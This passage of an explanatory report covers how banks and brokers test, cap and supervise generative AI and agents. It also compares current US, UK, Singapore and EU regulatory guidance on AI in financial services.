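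Firms have adopted generative AI much faster than this kind of evidence has accumulated. FINRA's report for 2025 mentioned three uses at brokers, and its report for 2026 added a dozen, including drafting, coding and financial modelling. This growth shows that firms find the tools useful, but not that they make better decisions with them.

### Work that tests leave out

Critics of wider use point out that exams, and even the most realistic work tests, cover only part of the job. This is a strong objection to replacing an analyst with a model, but a weaker one to using a model for one narrow task, such as copying figures from accounts, because a bank can test the model on that task using its own past cases.

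A language model may have already read about the outcomes of the past cases it is tested on, a problem called look-ahead bias. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US bank regulators, mentions testing a model on cases and periods outside the data used to develop it. A bank that builds a statistical credit model can do this because it knows which loans it used. But it usually doesn't know what a language model has read, so it can't rule out look-ahead bias. Loans to small private businesses are safer test cases because there is much less about them online.

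The cleanest test is to run the model on new applications without acting on its answers, then see which borrowers repay. With five-year loans, the supplier may have replaced the model several times before enough borrowers have repaid or defaulted. A bank can get results sooner by testing the model against an earlier outcome, such as a missed payment in the first year, but it then learns less about the losses that matter most.

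### Rare, large losses

An average can look excellent while hiding a small chance of disaster. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 test decisions without a serious failure. If its true rate of serious failure were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the test is still compatible with a serious failure in roughly one decision out of 330. If each failure could cost $5 million, the bank can't rule out an average loss of

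0.003 × $5,000,000 = $15,000

per decision. Ruling out an average loss above $150 would take a clean run of about 100,000 decisions.

The best reply is that a bank doesn't have to know the probability of a failure if it can limit the damage. If it caps the loss from any one decision at $50,000, the same 0.3% chance of failure gives an average loss of at most $150 per decision. Banks already do this with people. Junior lenders can usually approve only small loans, and traders have position limits. Debevoise reports that FINRA likewise encourages firms to set guardrails on what AI agents can do.

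Caps work well for lending, where decisions are separate and fairly slow. For trading, a cap on each order isn't enough, because an agent can place thousands of small orders that add up to a huge position. The firm also needs a limit on the total position and a program outside the agent's control that stops the agent at that limit. Even then, the firm may have to accept a poor price when it sells what the agent bought.

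### The same mistake at many firms

Suppose ten banks each use a model that misjudges 5% of borrowers of a certain kind. If the models' errors are independent, the chance that at least five banks misjudge the same borrower is about one in 16,000. If all ten banks use the same model in the same way, the chance is one in 20, because they are either all right or all wrong. Each bank's error rate is 5% in both cases, so no bank could tell from its own records whether its errors were shared.

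If many banks used models that made the same mistake, they would end up with similar bad loans. The effects of a shared mistake could spread within minutes in trading. If many funds' models respond to a piece of news by selling the same share, its price falls, which can lead other models and people to sell as well.

The Financial Stability Board warned in November 2024 that widespread use of the same models and data could make firms' trading, lending and pricing more alike. The Mills Review found in July 2026 that supervisors can no longer look at firms only one at a time, because firms' dependence on the same AI creates risks for the whole system (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026, *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*). Both warn about what could happen, but it is not known how alike banks' decisions have become.

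One reply is that people also make the same mistakes as each other. Analysts have reasons to keep their forecasts close to one another's, and many lenders relied on the same credit scores long before language models existed. Banks that share a model would also give it different data and instructions and apply different lending limits to its answers, so the example of ten identical banks is an extreme case.

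Buying models from different suppliers may help less than it seems, because the models can still make the same mistakes, as they did on exam questions. A bank could reduce this risk by letting analysts form a view before they see the model's output, which would preserve some of the variety in human judgement.

An individual bank has neither the information nor much incentive to deal with the wider problem. The Federal Reserve recommends that each bank consider what its own models have in common, such as data or assumptions, because one fault could affect several of them. But a bank doesn't know which models its competitors use on the same borrowers. Only a supervisor could collect that information from every bank.

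### Who answers for a mistake

A model can't pay compensation, lose a licence or go to prison. Some critics think this is reason enough not to use one for financial decisions, because people who make decisions about other people's money should have something to lose. But a spreadsheet can't do these things either. The firm that uses it is responsible for the results, and regulators apply the same principle to AI.

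This reply works only if the person who signs has a real chance to find the mistake. Someone who approves 120 memos in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, and may take the blame for a mistake they had no power to prevent.

The Federal Reserve has a useful standard called "effective challenge". The people who question a model need relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed. The standard was written for statistical models, but a bank could apply it to anyone who reviews a language model's work. For example, a junior analyst might well spot an error in a draft but lack the standing to delay a deal that senior colleagues want to close.

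### Current rules

Four of the main sets of rules and guidance compare as follows. Only the EU's is a law that sets detailed duties for a particular financial use of AI.

| Where it applies | Testing | Human oversight | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banks' statistical models | Validation, generally before first use, then monitoring | Challenge by independent experts | The bank, with clearly assigned roles |
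| US brokers' use of generative AI | Tests of reliability and accuracy, with logs of prompts and outputs | The firm decides where agents need it | The firm |
| Singapore's financial institutions | Controls over the life of each system, from October 2028 | Oversight by the board and senior management, from October 2027 | The firm, including for AI from suppliers |
| Credit scoring of individuals in the EU | Risk management and appropriate accuracy, from December 2027 | Trained people with authority to intervene | Divided between the developer and the lender |

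The US bank guidance replaced a version from 2011 and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and agents, which the regulators describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a statistical model that estimates a borrower's chance of default, but not a language model that writes the credit memo. Each bank has to use its own risk management to determine suitable controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

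The guidance is also not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators were planning in April 2026 to ask for information on AI models, including generative AI and agents.

FINRA holds that its existing rules apply whatever technology a broker uses, and its suggestions on testing, logs and human review create no new legal duties. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) goes further, arguing that a firm's obligations change materially once a system can act rather than only produce text. The two positions are compatible because the same duty to supervise trading requires much more of a firm whose agent places orders than of one whose agent drafts notes.

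The SEC's priorities set out what its examiners will look at, including investment advisers' recommendations, compliance programmes and fiduciary duty, which is the duty to put the client's interests first. They are not standards for AI. Hunter (2026), in *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities*, explains that the document refers to "super intelligence" because a September executive order tells federal agencies to use that term for AI. She also cites a law firm's view that the emphasis has moved from what firms claim about their AI to how they protect themselves against AI-enabled threats, such as faked voices.

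InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026) reports that examiners are also asking how firms train and supervise staff who use AI. The SEC has adopted AI as decision support for its own work. Hunter reports that its examiners are to use AI to supplement their judgement, not replace it.

The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, reports that one in five UK adults is already open to letting AI make financial decisions for them. The Mills Review made seven recommendations to the FCA's board, such as monitoring the move to autonomous models and adapting the rules to it. These are not yet requirements, so for now firms have to apply two general regimes. One makes named senior managers personally accountable for their areas, and the other requires good outcomes for retail customers. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* states that both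 regimes will stay as they are, though the law firm expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI.

Singapore has gone further in covering language models explicitly. The guidelines that its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued on 7 October 2026 apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents. Boards and senior managers must oversee AI effectively and set out how much AI risk the firm will accept (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). Firms can adjust the controls to the size of the risk (Tan, 2026; Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*), so a tool that summarises meetings needs lighter controls than one that helps to approve loans.

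CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that financial firms in Singapore are accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even when another company developed or runs it. This may be hard to put into practice, because a bank that rents a model usually can't inspect its training data. But the bank can test the model's answers and choose another supplier if the results are poor. The oversight requirements take effect first and the more technical controls a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

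The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Developers must manage the risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it effectively and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. Lenders must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, and many must assess the effect on applicants' fundamental rights before they first use the system. EU lawmakers have postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. This high-risk category covers lending to individuals, so it doesn't include a model that helps a bank assess a large company.

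Rules for agents that act on their own are the least developed. In July 2026, MAS proposed more safety checks before agents carry out tasks in areas such as wealth management, according to CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026). Tan reports that MAS will consult the industry again in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful. In the United States, a broker that lets an agent trade without approval of each order must still meet all its existing duties, but FINRA lets the firm decide when a person must step in.
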